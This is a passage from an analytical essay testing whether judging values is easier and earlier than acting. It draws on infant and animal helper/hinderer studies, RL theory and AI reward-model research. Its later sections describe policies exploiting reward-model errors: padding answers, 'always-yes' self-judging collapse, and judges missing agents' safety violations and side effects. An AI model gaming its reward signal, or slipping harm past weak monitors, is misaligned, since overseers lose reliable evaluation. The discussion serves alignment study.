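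In the first, 24 bonobos watched animated films of the hill scenario on a tablet. The experimenter then covered two identical pieces of apple with paper cut-outs of the helper and the hinderer, and the bonobo pointed to one and got the apple under it. Over four choices each, the bonobos picked the hinderer 62.5% of the time (p = 0.011). When the characters pushed a lifeless ball instead of a climber, the bonobos picked the character that pushed it down only 43.8% of the time, so a preference for downward pushes does not explain the result.

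On their first choice, however, the bonobos split evenly. Experiments with infants usually count only the first choice, and by that standard these bonobos showed no preference. The overall result comes from the other three choices, across which they picked the hinderer two-thirds of the time. The apple reward cannot explain this later preference, because it followed first choices of the helper and the hinderer equally often. The bonobos watched both films again before every choice and may have needed the extra viewings.

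The second experiment used people. One person dropped a toy out of reach, a helper tried to hand it back, and a hinderer snatched it away. The helper and hinderer then each held out a piece of apple. The 22 bonobos approached the hinderer 55.1% of the time, which is not significantly more than half. The 14 adult bonobos did so 60.7% of the time, which is only just significantly more than half (p = 0.047).

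The third experiment is weaker than it looks. Eighteen adult bonobos first chose four times between two people who had not yet done anything. If a bonobo favoured one of them, the researchers made that person the helper and the other the hinderer. After the show, ten bonobos chose the hinderer more often than before and three chose him less often. But some increase would occur even if the show had no effect, because a bonobo that picks at random will often favour one person by luck in the early choices and not in the later ones. If all the bonobos had picked at random throughout, the future hinderer would have received 31% of the early choices and 50% of the later ones, a rise of 19 percentage points, compared with the actual rise of about 13.

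Krupenye and Hare think bonobos are drawn to powerful individuals. A hinderer gets its way at another's expense, much as a dominant animal does, and dominant animals make valuable allies. They point out that wild bonobos beg from high-ranking animals even for food they could easily get themselves. In the fourth experiment, one shape repeatedly pushed another off a spot and took its place. Twenty-four bonobos chose the dominant shape 60.4% of the time (p = 0.008), although 16 of them chose each shape equally often. Krupenye and Hare accept that dominance may explain only part of the preference for hinderers.

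A bonobo that reaches for the hinderer may therefore be judging which character would be a useful ally, without judging whether hindering is good. Researchers could test this by showing bonobos a character that wins contests and helps the climber, and another that loses contests and hinders it. If bonobos are attracted to power, they should choose the helper.

The bonobos' ages also matter to the claim that judgment develops before agency. In the first experiment, only the adults, aged nine and over, reliably chose the hinderer. The nine bonobos aged four to eight had no preference, though they could point to what they wanted, as the adults did. If this difference is real, bonobos develop social evaluation years after they develop much of their agency. Nine animals are too few to settle the question, and the researchers could not test any bonobo younger than four.

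### The hill show with macaques and dogs

In *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer* (2025), Hirel, Meunier and colleagues showed the bonobo films to 12 Tonkean macaques aged 1 to 24, using almost the same procedure. In 48 choices, the macaques picked the helper 26 times and the hinderer 22 times. On their first choice, six picked the helper and six picked the hinderer. When the pushed object was lifeless, they chose the upward pusher 21 times and the downward pusher 27 times. Age made no reliable difference.

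The experiment was too small to rule out much. If each choice is treated as independent, the result is compatible with a true rate of choosing the helper from about 40% to 68%, which includes the 64% from the pooled infant studies. Even if macaques preferred hinderers as strongly as the bonobos seemed to, an experiment with 48 choices would detect this only about one time in three.

The macaques also watched the screen only about 40% of the time, although the experimenter called to them and showed them food when they looked away. Hirel and colleagues suggest other reasons the test may have failed. Macaques may not see a shape with googly eyes as somebody, since in earlier work macaques used a person's head and body, not the eyes, to judge what the person was attending to. They may not have connected the shapes on the screen with the paper cut-outs, or they may have been more interested in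 the food under the cut-outs than in the characters.

McAuliffe, Bogese and colleagues, including Kiley Hamlin, showed 27 pet dogs at Yale a live version of the hill show in *Do Dogs Prefer Helpers in an Infant-Based Social Evaluation Task?* (2019). The climber's eyes pointed uphill, the owners kept their eyes shut during the show, and no food was involved. Fifteen dogs approached the helper first, which was not significantly more than chance (p = 0.701). Twenty approached whichever character was on the left (p = 0.019), so the characters' positions influenced the dogs more than their behaviour in the show did.

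The dogs spent longer exploring the hinderer, but this extra interest appeared only in the 16 of 27 dogs for which the hinderer was the yellow triangle. The dogs also spent longer on the yellow triangle than on the blue square, so they may have been responding to the triangle's appearance rather than puzzling over the hinderer's behaviour.

| Species | Show | Animals | First choices for the helper | All choices for the helper |
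|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonobos | Film | 24 | 12 | 36 of 96 |
| Tonkean macaques | Film | 12 | 6 | 26 of 48 |
| Dogs | Live puppets | 27 | 15 | One choice each |

Across the three species, 33 of 63 animals (52%) chose the helper first, close to the 49% of infants in ManyBabies 4. Hirel and colleagues cite that infant result as a reason to doubt the hill scenario itself. If human infants don't reliably choose the helper, the animals' even split is no longer evidence that they differ from infants.

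Bottlenose dolphins have watched a version of the test with movements better suited to them. Hirel and colleagues report that the dolphins distinguished the prosocial character from the antisocial one and seemed to expect others to spend time with the prosocial one. The dolphins could expect this without preferring helpers themselves.

### Dogs and people

Other researchers have used human actors, whom a dog has more reason to care about. In a 2015 experiment, a dog's owner struggled to open a container and asked one of two people for help. That person either helped or refused, while the other did nothing. Dogs later avoided the person who had refused, but showed no preference for the one who had helped. McAuliffe and colleagues advise caution about this result because the dogs did not avoid the refuser on the first trial. The dogs received food from whomever they chose on each trial, so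 the food may have shaped their later choices.

*Impact of the Dog–Human Bond on Canine Social Evaluation* (Richards, Silver and Santos, 2023) reports an experiment modelled closely on that one, which found the opposite pattern. Thirteen dogs preferred the person who had helped their owner to a neutral person (p = 0.003). Twelve other dogs did not avoid the person who had refused to help their owner (p = 0.713). The team had planned to test 60 dogs but had to stop at 37 because of the Covid pandemic.

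Richards and colleagues suggest that a dog's attachment to its owner might explain such mixed results, since dogs whose owners described them as more attached were more likely to choose the helper. That condition included only 13 dogs, so the idea needs testing in a larger study. A dog is also affected by what happens to its owner, so even a reliable preference for someone who helped the owner would differ from an infant's preference for someone who helped a stranger.

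*Do dogs form reputations of humans?* (Jim, Belfiore and colleagues, 2025) used a scenario that did not involve the dogs' owners. Twenty pet dogs watched one woman feed another dog and a second woman refuse to feed it. Twenty more watched the women go through the same motions with no dog there. Neither group later preferred the generous woman. All 40 dogs also dealt directly with a generous and a selfish woman, and then chose between them up to 12 times, getting sausage only if they chose the generous one. As a group, they still chose at random. Only three dogs reliably preferred one woman, and one of those three preferred the selfish woman. Fifteen dogs kept going to the same side.

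These dogs ranged from 1 to 12 years old, and age made no difference. However, Jim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which adult dogs, but not puppies, came to prefer a generous person to an ungenerous one after dealing with both. That would fit the idea that dogs learn to evaluate people through experience, by which time they can already do a great deal.

### Capuchins and refusals

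The best evidence that an animal evaluates how people treat one another comes from a 2013 study of seven tufted capuchin monkeys. Each monkey watched one person fail to open a container and then hold it out to a second person, who helped in some sessions and turned away in others. Both people then offered the monkey identical food pellets. Each monkey chose between the two offers 72 times after seeing help and 72 times after seeing a refusal.

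The monkeys took food less often from the person who refused to help than from the person she refused (p = 0.035). When she helped, they showed no preference between the two people.

The controls are better than in most of this research. When the second person failed to respond because she was busy with a container of her own, the monkeys did not avoid her. When she turned away though nobody had asked for anything, they took food from each person equally often, 36 times on average. The monkeys therefore seemed to respond to the refusal of a request, not to the turned body or the lack of help alone.

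But these results all come from the same seven monkeys. In the second experiment, the bias against the refuser was not significant, even in a one-sided test (p = 0.095), until the researchers left out a monkey that favoured the refuser. The monkeys also knew the actors well. They may have avoided the refuser out of simple prudence, since someone who refuses requests could be unpleasant to deal with.

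According to Hirel and colleagues, marmosets and squirrel monkeys likewise avoided people who had exchanged things unfairly. Results from other species conflict. Cats had no preference for people who helped their owners, and Asian elephants gave no sign of forming views about people. Richards and colleagues describe two studies of great apes. In one, orangutans preferred a generous person who had dealt with them directly, while chimpanzees had no preference. In the other, chimpanzees preferred a person they had seen giving food to a beggar, while orangutans had no preference.

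Even when animals favour one person, researchers may disagree about what this means. In one experiment, horses watched videos of one person treating a horse well and another treating it badly. Jim and colleagues report that the horses later touched the second person more, which the original researchers interpreted as appeasement. Hirel and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that horses prefer generous people.

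### What these tests can detect

A test that finds no preference is informative only if it would have detected an existing one. The dogs in the sausage experiment did not choose the generous woman even when choosing her was the only way to be fed. If the method cannot detect a dog's interest in food, it is unlikely to detect a mild preference for people who are kind to other dogs.

Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025), in *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, showed four chimpanzees and 16 university students 200 short clips of social interactions, such as grooming, playing and hitting. After each clip, the participant touched either the individual who had acted or the recipient. Other people had rated how much each act benefited its recipient on a six-point scale. For each extra point, participants were about 2.7 percentage points more likely to touch the individual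 who had acted.

Brocard and colleagues found no reliable difference between the species and conclude that chimpanzees and humans perceive such acts similarly. The comparison is imprecise because it included only four chimpanzees, whose rate of touching the one who had acted could be anywhere from 16 percentage points below the humans' rate to 11 points above it. Participants were also drawn to whoever moved more. The students' results are more informative, because adults can certainly tell grooming from hitting, yet their choices only weakly reflected the difference. A weak preference in this kind of test is therefore poor evidence that the ability to judge is weak.

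The animal studies share the infant studies' small samples and heavy reliance on a few shows, and they have problems of their own. Nearly all use human actors or cartoon shapes instead of members of the animal's own species, because researchers cannot train an animal to be reliably generous or selfish. Most also leave out a neutral character, so researchers cannot tell whether the animal is drawn to the good partner or avoiding the bad one. *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring* argues that these two tendencies evolve separately and that avoidance should be more common, because a bad partner usually harms an animal more than a missed chance to cooperate does.

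### Useful partners and kind strangers

Many animals value particular partners as well as things like food and safety. McAuliffe and colleagues describe reef fish that watch cleaner fish at work on other fish and approach the cleaners that behave well. *Social evaluation of skilfulness in Tonkean macaques and brown capuchins* (Hirel, Marziliano and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which chimpanzees and coral trout recruited the most skilful partners for a joint task. The chimpanzees seem to have chosen by a simple rule, keeping a partner after a success and switching after a failure.

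Many animals judge potential partners by how useful those partners are to them. A trout can pick a good hunting partner without caring how that partner treats others. Capable agents can therefore be good judges of what benefits them without any known preference for individuals who help strangers. The evidence for such a preference outside humans is thin. In the capuchin experiments, which had the best controls, the monkeys avoided individuals who refused to help but did not favour helpers.

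Tan, Ariely and Hare (2017), in *Bonobos respond prosocially toward members of other groups*, found that bonobos voluntarily helped an unfamiliar bonobo from another group to get food, even when it had not asked. If the hill results are right, bonobos also choose the character that pushes a climber down, so an animal can be generous to strangers and still favour an individual that is not, perhaps because a strong ally is more useful to it than a kind one.

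## Whether early judgment shows that judgment is easy to learn

Even if children did develop the ability to judge before the ability to act, Millidge's conclusion about AI would need two more assumptions: that children judge early because judging is easy to learn, and that whatever is easy for a child to learn is easy for any mind.

A skill that children learn early is not necessarily easy for a machine to learn. Children hold conversations years before they can do long division, but engineers built machines that could divide long before they built one that could converse. The order in which children learn skills depends on what human brains are ready for and what adults teach, and machines need not follow it.

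### Abilities that nobody had to learn

Children may judge early because they never had to learn how, an explanation Kiley Hamlin favours. In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues argued that the early appearance of social evaluation supports the view that it is a biological adaptation. *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* suggests that the tendencies cooperation depends on could emerge even without particular experience of help or harm.

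If Hamlin is right, early judgment is no evidence that judging is easy to learn. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, uses "innate" to mean "unlearned" and describes a Saharan desert ant that wanders in search of food and then walks straight back to its nest, a hole in nearly featureless ground. The ant tracks its direction by the sun and its distance by the number of steps it has taken. It does this without learning how, but a mind that lacked the ant's equipment might find it very hard to learn.

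The best evidence that social evaluation is unlearned comes from *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025), which found that five-day-olds paid more attention to helping than to hindering. The newborns saw two films side by side. In both, a grey ball twice moved up a slope and slid back. A second ball then pushed it to the top in one film and to the bottom in the other. Eighteen newborns looked at the helping film for 45.6 seconds and the hindering film for 30.1. In a repeat with 18 others, the times were 45.2 and 28.2 seconds. In each group, 14 of the 18 looked longer at the helping film. Another 18 newborns saw films in which the pushed ball showed no signs of life, and they had no reliable preference.

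The result with the lifeless ball rules out a liking for upward pushes, but the newborns may still have been responding to movement. The live ball had already tried to climb, so the helper continued its movement and the hinderer reversed it. Geraci and colleagues accept that the newborns may have preferred balls that moved in line with each other, without any sense that one was helping.

Carruthers looks for three kinds of evidence that a trait is innate: it would have been a useful adaptation, it develops in people everywhere, and it appears in infancy, when there has been little chance to learn it. A preference for helpers would have been useful, and the newborn result suggests that it appears early. But the evidence that it develops everywhere is poor, because ManyBabies 4 tested infants on five continents and found no preference.

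The younger the infants who can judge, the less they can have learned, so the newborn result is weak evidence that judging is easy to learn. Older infants have had time to learn, but they have also had a great deal of experience. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) estimates that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten hours a day and hears a million words a month. At that rate, a six-month-old has seen about 650,000 objects and heard six million words. Whether judging is easy to learn depends on how many examples a learner needs, and a child's age is a poor guide to that number.

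The limited amount of information a genome can hold gives no reason to think that judging is simpler than acting. Millidge might argue that this limit means inborn abilities must be fairly simple, but foals inherit most of what they need to walk, so the same reasoning would imply that walking is simple too.

### Why children act late

Cusack and colleagues point out that chickens and horses walk on the day they are born, while humans take about a year. According to *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, human newborns have fairly advanced perception and thinking, but their motor development is much slower. Part of the delay between judging and acting may therefore be the time infants need to gain strength and control of their limbs. Researchers who let infants control events by sucking or kicking find some agency months before infants can reach for things.

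Older children face other obstacles. A four-year-old who wants ice cream may know that it is in the freezer and that she could reach it from a chair, but her parents have told her not to climb, and she has no money to buy any. Her failure to get the ice cream is weak evidence that planning is hard to learn. An AI system does not have to wait for muscles to grow, or for permission as a child does, so these delays do not show what will be difficult for it.

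Cusack and colleagues propose that infants are also helpless for so long because they are building a general picture of the world from what they see and hear. Developers train large AI models in a similar way, first teaching them to predict their data and only later adapting them to particular tasks. Brain scans show that many of the networks found in adults, including some involved in control and attention, are already active in the first months. The researchers also cite simulated agents that adapted more easily to new movements if they had first learned by watching.

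On this theory, the infant first acquires knowledge that she later uses both to sort things into categories and to choose actions. Telling good from bad is a kind of sorting, so the theory doesn't support the precedence claim, even though the infant observes before she acts.

### If children learn their values

Many psychologists think that children learn most of their values from experience and from other people. In *Is morality a gadget?*, Heyes (2019) distinguishes between what a child inherits through her genes, what she learns from her own experience, and what she learns from other people. Learning from other people can make a very hard problem easy. For example, children in West Africa learn from adults how to scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, while anyone who looked for a safe method alone would probably die before finding one.

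Heyes does not claim to know how much of morality children learn in this way, but she thinks psychologists are too quick to call an early ability innate, given how fast infants learn. For example, if Scarf and colleagues are right about the disputed hill experiment, infants came to like the helper within minutes because they saw it together with an enjoyable bounce.

If values are mostly learned, they should depend on a child's experience. Some of the fairness research fits this, since Swedish and Samburu infants seemed to expect different things. Zeng and colleagues' finding that only infants with both siblings and daycare experience told protectors from aggressors fits too. A child raised among adults who admired bullies should come to prefer the hinderer. New experience should also be able to change or even reverse a reaction. Heyes describes an experiment in which adults saw someone grimace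 while they were smiling, or smile while they were grimacing, just 16 times. Afterwards they were more likely than other people to smile at a grimace and grimace at a smile.

If infants learn to favour helping, newborns should not favour it before they have seen any, but the results from the newborn films seem to contradict this. Newborns' crying might help to settle the matter, but the two sides cite conflicting findings. Heyes cites a 1971 study in which newborns cried more at recordings of their own cries than at another newborn's. This would make sense if they had learned to connect the sound of their own crying with being upset. Geraci and colleagues cite other studies in which newborns were more distressed by another baby's cry than by their own, and treat this as a possible early form of empathy.

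Ruffman and Kong (2026), in *A sociomoral quarrel*, reviewed the main evidence for innate morality and found none of it clear. They date the first moral understanding to about 18 to 24 months, when children come to see themselves as separate from other people, whose feelings may differ from their own. By that age most children can walk, and many are beginning to use simple tools. If Ruffman and Kong are right, children develop moral judgment after they have already gained considerable ability to act.

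Children may also work out their values through their own dealings with others. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, call this the constructivist view. They point out that it can explain why young people sometimes reject their elders' values, which neither inheritance nor copying explains well. They also report that one-year-olds increasingly help and hit people, and that their families respond with strong encouragement or disapproval. If children learn right from wrong partly from these responses, they have to act before they can judge.

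These accounts can be combined, because nobody can learn without some inborn means of learning. Carruthers thinks that people have inborn emotional mechanisms that let them pick up the values of their culture quickly. In that case, children would learn their values easily, but only because they were born with these mechanisms. For example, a girl who hits her brother may be upset by his crying and by her mother's angry face. A system that did not react to either would receive the same information but would not have the same reason to change its behaviour.

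*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, applies this point to AI. It argues that the way people respond to their upbringing depends on how human brains work, so an AI raised like a child would turn out differently. This is a good objection to assuming that what children learn easily, any mind would learn easily. It does not show that AI systems find human values hard to learn. Developers train language models on far more writing about right and wrong than any child will ever read, and this may make up for the lack of a human brain. Experiments on the models are a better way to find out than studies of children.

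### A million plans and one look

Millidge also argues that checking something is generally easier than producing it, as with mathematical proofs. This argument does not depend on child development, and much of it is true.

A plan with 20 steps and two options at each step has 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, possible versions. If only one version works, and nothing shows whether it has worked until the end, someone who tried one version a second could need 12 days to find it, although checking one finished result might take a single look.

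The gap depends on how much the planner learns as she goes. If she could see after each step whether it was right, she would need at most two tries per step, or 40 in all. Most real plans give only some of this feedback. For example, a toddler who drags a chair towards a shelf can see that it is getting closer, but not whether it will be high enough.

The argument also assumes that the checker already knows what to look for. A programmer can give a computer the rules of proof because mathematicians have written them down. But nobody has written a complete set of rules for judging whether an outcome is good, so a child or an AI system has to learn how to check outcomes before checking them can be easy.

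Learning to check a plan can be as hard as finding one. Suppose a child is learning which situations are good. Each situation has 20 features that can be present or absent, and an adult will tell her whether any situation she describes is good. If she knows that a situation is good exactly when one particular feature is present, but not which feature, she can find it with five well-chosen questions, because each answer can rule out about half of the remaining features. But if knowing whether some combinations are good tells her nothing about the others, she has to ask about all 1,048,576.

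Human values are more complex than a single feature but more orderly than a million unrelated verdicts. The example shows that a learner's existing assumptions affect how easily she learns to judge. Two learners with different assumptions could agree about every situation they had been taught and still disagree about new ones. A child's inborn tendencies and earlier experience may give her assumptions that suit human values. Whether an AI system has suitable assumptions depends on its design and training.

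### Good states and good actions

Even a perfect judge of finished outcomes may be unable to judge a plan. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards how to act, has separate terms for these two kinds of judgment.

The reward r(s) is a number for how good it is to be in a state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts in the best possible way. (This is the optimal Q. Other versions assume that the agent goes on to act less well.) When each action has a certain result, the two are related by a form of the Bellman equation:

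Q(s, a) = r(s′) + the highest available Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the state the action leads to, and a′ is any action the agent could take next. No rewards follow the last action, so its Q equals its reward.

For example, the toddler who wants a rabbit from a high shelf might have time for only three actions before dinner. Having the rabbit at the end is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. She can get it by dragging a chair over, climbing up and taking it. The immediate reward, r, is 0 whether she starts by dragging the chair or stretching up an arm, because the rabbit is still on the shelf. But Q, which includes the reward she can still get later, is 1 for dragging the chair and 0 for stretching, because stretching uses up an action she needs. She can therefore know that having the rabbit is better than not having it without knowing which action is better.

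Anyone who knows the optimal Q can choose well by picking the action with the highest value. They may lack the strength to carry it out, and finding the best action among millions takes work, but they have nothing more to learn about which actions are good. Judging actions accurately by their consequences therefore takes at least as much knowledge of the world as choosing them well.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the gap in difficulty between r and Q can be very large. In one of their problems, a player has a row of switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". She can give up at the start for half a point, or set the switches one at a time and get a full point if the final setting meets every condition and nothing if it doesn't. Checking a finished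 setting is simple, but finding the best first move is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every list, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding the Q of that move is also NP-complete, so judging the move is no easier than choosing it.

Judging an action can even be harder than choosing it. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example that works like a row of lamps. The goal is to have every lamp off, and each move flips two of them. The goal is reachable only if the number of lit lamps is even, because no move changes whether that number is even or odd. For a long row, determining whether the number is even is much harder than checking that all the lamps are off, at least for a circuit with a fixed number of layers. But the player can follow the best policy, which is always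 to switch off two lit lamps, without knowing whether she will succeed.

These results show how complicated the correct answers are, but not how quickly a child or a machine would learn them. In simulated robot tasks, Zhu and colleagues' approximations of the reward were also consistently more accurate than their approximations of the optimal Q. They add that the reward is typically much easier to learn than the way actions change the world. Both points support Millidge on finished states. But programmers had defined the rewards in those tasks, so correct examples were easy to obtain. Correct examples of kindness are harder to obtain, and people disagree about some of them.

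### Judging an outcome and judging a plan

A three-year-old can see that her brother has his rabbit back and is smiling. If she already cares whether he is happy, she can easily judge that this outcome is good. Some finished outcomes are harder to judge because what matters is out of sight. For instance, a room may look tidy because someone has pushed all the toys under the bed.

Now suppose her brother asks whether he should drag the chair over or shake the shelf. To answer well, she has to know that a chair can bear his weight, that he could reach the rabbit from it, and that shaking the shelf might bring a lamp down on his head. She would need the same knowledge to plan how to get the rabbit herself, so judging his options requires much of what planning requires.

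In the hill experiment, infants see the climber reach the top or land at the bottom, so they do not have to predict what a push will do. The apple-collecting task came closer to testing judgment of actions, and three-year-olds did little or no better than chance both at choosing a rock to move and at saying which character had helped. This roughly fits the idea that judging an action and choosing one depend on the same knowledge, although the two tasks were not closely matched.

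The difference also affects Millidge's argument that a judge who is unsure can be cautious and assume the worst. This does little harm when the judge only rates finished outcomes, but someone choosing what to do cannot treat every option as bad, because doing nothing is also an option and may be the worst one. An AI system meant to follow human values as it acts has to judge its actions before it takes them, when there is no outcome to look at yet.

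A single experiment could test these abilities separately in children. A researcher could show three- to five-year-olds a puzzle box with a toy inside and ask each child which of two pictures shows the puzzle solved, which of two first moves another child should make, and which of the same two moves she would make herself. Each question has two options, so the chance of guessing correctly is the same for all three, and children could answer by pointing. If judging actions takes the same knowledge as choosing them, children should recognise the solved puzzle first and then improve on both questions about moves at about the same age. If they could reliably advise another child long before they could choose the right move themselves, judgment would develop before action for plans as well as outcomes.

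## Judging and acting in trained AI systems

Developers can save copies of an AI system throughout its training and test each copy later to see which abilities the system acquires first. This makes trained AI systems a better test of Millidge's wider argument than children are. They are also the only non-animal learners available for testing it.

In a 2024 essay, Millidge cites evidence from AI that small reward models work well and that language models judge ethical cases about as well as people do. Language models learn by predicting text, and people write a great deal about their values, so Millidge thinks the models come to understand values almost as a by-product. The essay contrasts this with AI agents, which struggle to pursue a goal over many steps.

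The remark about agents is out of date. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The order still fits the claim that judgment develops before action, because language models could discuss right and wrong before they could do a day's programming. But the lag was short and partly reflects what developers chose to teach first.

### What small reward models can judge

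To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores predicts the choice. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

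Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, and Millidge points out that the part they add can be as small as a single layer. This is weak evidence that judging is simple, because the added layer only uses what the large model has already computed. The size of the whole reward model is a better guide to how simple judging is.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models. In most of the test, the model had to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The top scorer had eight billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. It did better on average than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that is probably many times larger.

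| What the model had to judge | Best reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer is factually correct | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Whether it follows a precise instruction | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Whether the maths is right | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Whether it handles a harmful request properly | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Whether it stays on the topic | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Whether several correct answers get similar scores | 81.2% | 81.1% |
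| Average | 84.1% | 79.5% |

The average score supports Millidge, and so does the high score on harmful requests, the part of the test closest to human values. The score for precise instructions does not, because the best reward model picked the right answer only two times in three. One of these instructions is to answer without using the letter "u", which a one-line computer program can check perfectly. So a task that is easy to check in principle can still be hard for a model to learn to check.

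A year later, the highest score in the *Skill-RM* (2026) comparison was 85.0%, less than a point higher. Agents improved a great deal in that time, and judging what they do is harder than judging a single answer. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested reward models and language-model judges on records of agents at work. Accuracy held steady on short records but dropped sharply on those longer than about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), where several judges did worse than guessing. They often overlooked a safety violation at the end of a record if the agent had done well up to then.

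*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 records of agents using websites. The language-model judges reliably detected when an agent repeated itself for no reason, scoring 84–90% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. They scored only 27–34% on unintended side effects. The side-effect scores are rough, because only 19 records contained side effects and the judges saw no screenshots. Side effects are particularly important to someone supervising an agent, because the agent can reach a good outcome and still do damage on the way.

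### How a policy finds the reward model's errors

Developers use the reward model to train the policy, which writes several answers to each request. The reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of rounds, this becomes a search for answers the reward model scores highly, including bad ones it overrates.

Even rare errors can dominate the results of such a search. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is excellent and the reward model gives it the top score, but also gives the top score to one in every 1,000 of the others. The model scores about 99.9% of answers correctly, yet about 11 in 10,000 get the top score and ten of those don't deserve it. A policy that learns from the top-scoring answers will learn mostly from wrongly scored ones, without any intention to cheat.

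*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a formula for a simpler case, in which a judge picks the best of N answers and the policy is not trained further. If the judge's scores correlate at ρ with true quality, the expected gain is ρ times the gain from a perfect judge. Searching through more answers therefore still helps, but by less than it would with a perfect judge. In a simulation with 4,096 answers and a correlation of 0.5, the imperfect judge achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain.

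Training a policy against a reward model can make the reward model's scores less reliable. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* recounts a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues optimised against a fixed reward model. Its scores kept rising while the "gold" reward, which stood for true quality, peaked and then fell. A likely reason is that training moves the policy's answers away from the examples the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in those examples, the policy can learn to pad its answers until they are useless while the scores keep rising.

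A model that judges its own answers can also raise its score by becoming a more lenient judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls the result "always-yes collapse". The model approves almost everything, so bad answers earn high rewards and training no longer improves the model's answers.

Millidge acknowledges that a policy optimised directly against a reward model without restraint can find the reward model's weak points, particularly when the policy is the more powerful of the two, as it usually is. Developers can restrain the policy by penalising answers that differ too much from those it gave before training, or by regularly correcting the reward model on the policy's latest answers. But a judge that needs this protection is not robust in the sense Millidge's argument requires. High test accuracy does not guarantee good training either. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model built from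 a different family of models than the policy could make the trained policy much worse, however accurate the reward model was on the test.

### Judging answers and producing them

Early research suggested the opposite of Millidge's view. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that AI models, unlike people, can produce impressive work without a matching ability to understand it. Its experiments with text and images mostly supported this, though the results varied by task. Developers have since replaced those models, but whether a model judges better than it produces still depends on the task.

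Mathematical proofs, Millidge's own example, support the claim fairly well. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked six models to check proofs of olympiad problems that human experts had graded. Accuracy ranged from 76.6% for a small open model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much narrower gap than one would expect from how well such models solve hard problems. Small models mostly erred by accepting flawed proofs, sometimes after filling in the missing step themselves. More specific instructions raised their accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

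Models often have more trouble checking their own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three small models on maths problems, one to solve them and the other only to judge whether its own solutions were right. They then tested how well the copies judged a different model's solutions.

| Size of model | Judging before training | Judging after learning to solve | Judging after learning to judge | Solving after learning to solve | Solving after learning to judge |
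|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve does not improve judging. The first claim holds for all three models, but the second holds only for the two smaller ones. The largest model judged almost as well after learning to solve as after learning to judge. The smallest model was initially less accurate than a coin toss at judging maths, so it had not learned to do this early.

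The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a much larger model, describes a similar problem. It reports that even advanced models that produce good work often struggle to tell whether it is correct when they have no right answer to compare it with. It also describes checking as easier to train than solving. Both can be true if checking is easy to teach but does not come automatically with the ability to solve.

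Other comparisons suggest that judging and producing draw on much of the same knowledge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models that answer questions better also tend to judge answers better, and that a model judges more accurately on questions it can answer itself. *UQ* (2025) found that as models improved, their ability to check answers to very hard questions grew faster than their ability to produce them, though the model that answered best was not always the best at checking.

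### Which ability appears first in training

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) provide the clearest evidence on which ability develops first. In *The Future of Facts*, they invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a suggested cure was right. All eight models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. In most of them, the gap closed with more training.

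Some models recognised facts at well above chance but could produce almost none, so guessing does not explain the gap, even though yes-or-no questions are easier to guess. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the old answers collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly. This is close to what Millidge means by "earlier and robustly", though it concerns facts and not values.

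Davidson and colleagues also found that the models' judgment could lag behind their behaviour. When they changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models switched to producing the new answer. But when asked about the old answer, the models still confirmed it, along with the new one.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for moral concepts in 37 copies of a small language model saved early in its training. It trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity to see whether they could separate two kinds of sentence. By step 1,000, a probe could separate sentences with morally loaded words ("She betrayed the woman") from neutral ones ("She greeted the woman"). By about step 5,000, a probe could separate sentences in which the moral difference depended on context, such as lying to protect a brother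 and lying to humiliate him. Probes for grammatical errors succeeded only at step 6,000.

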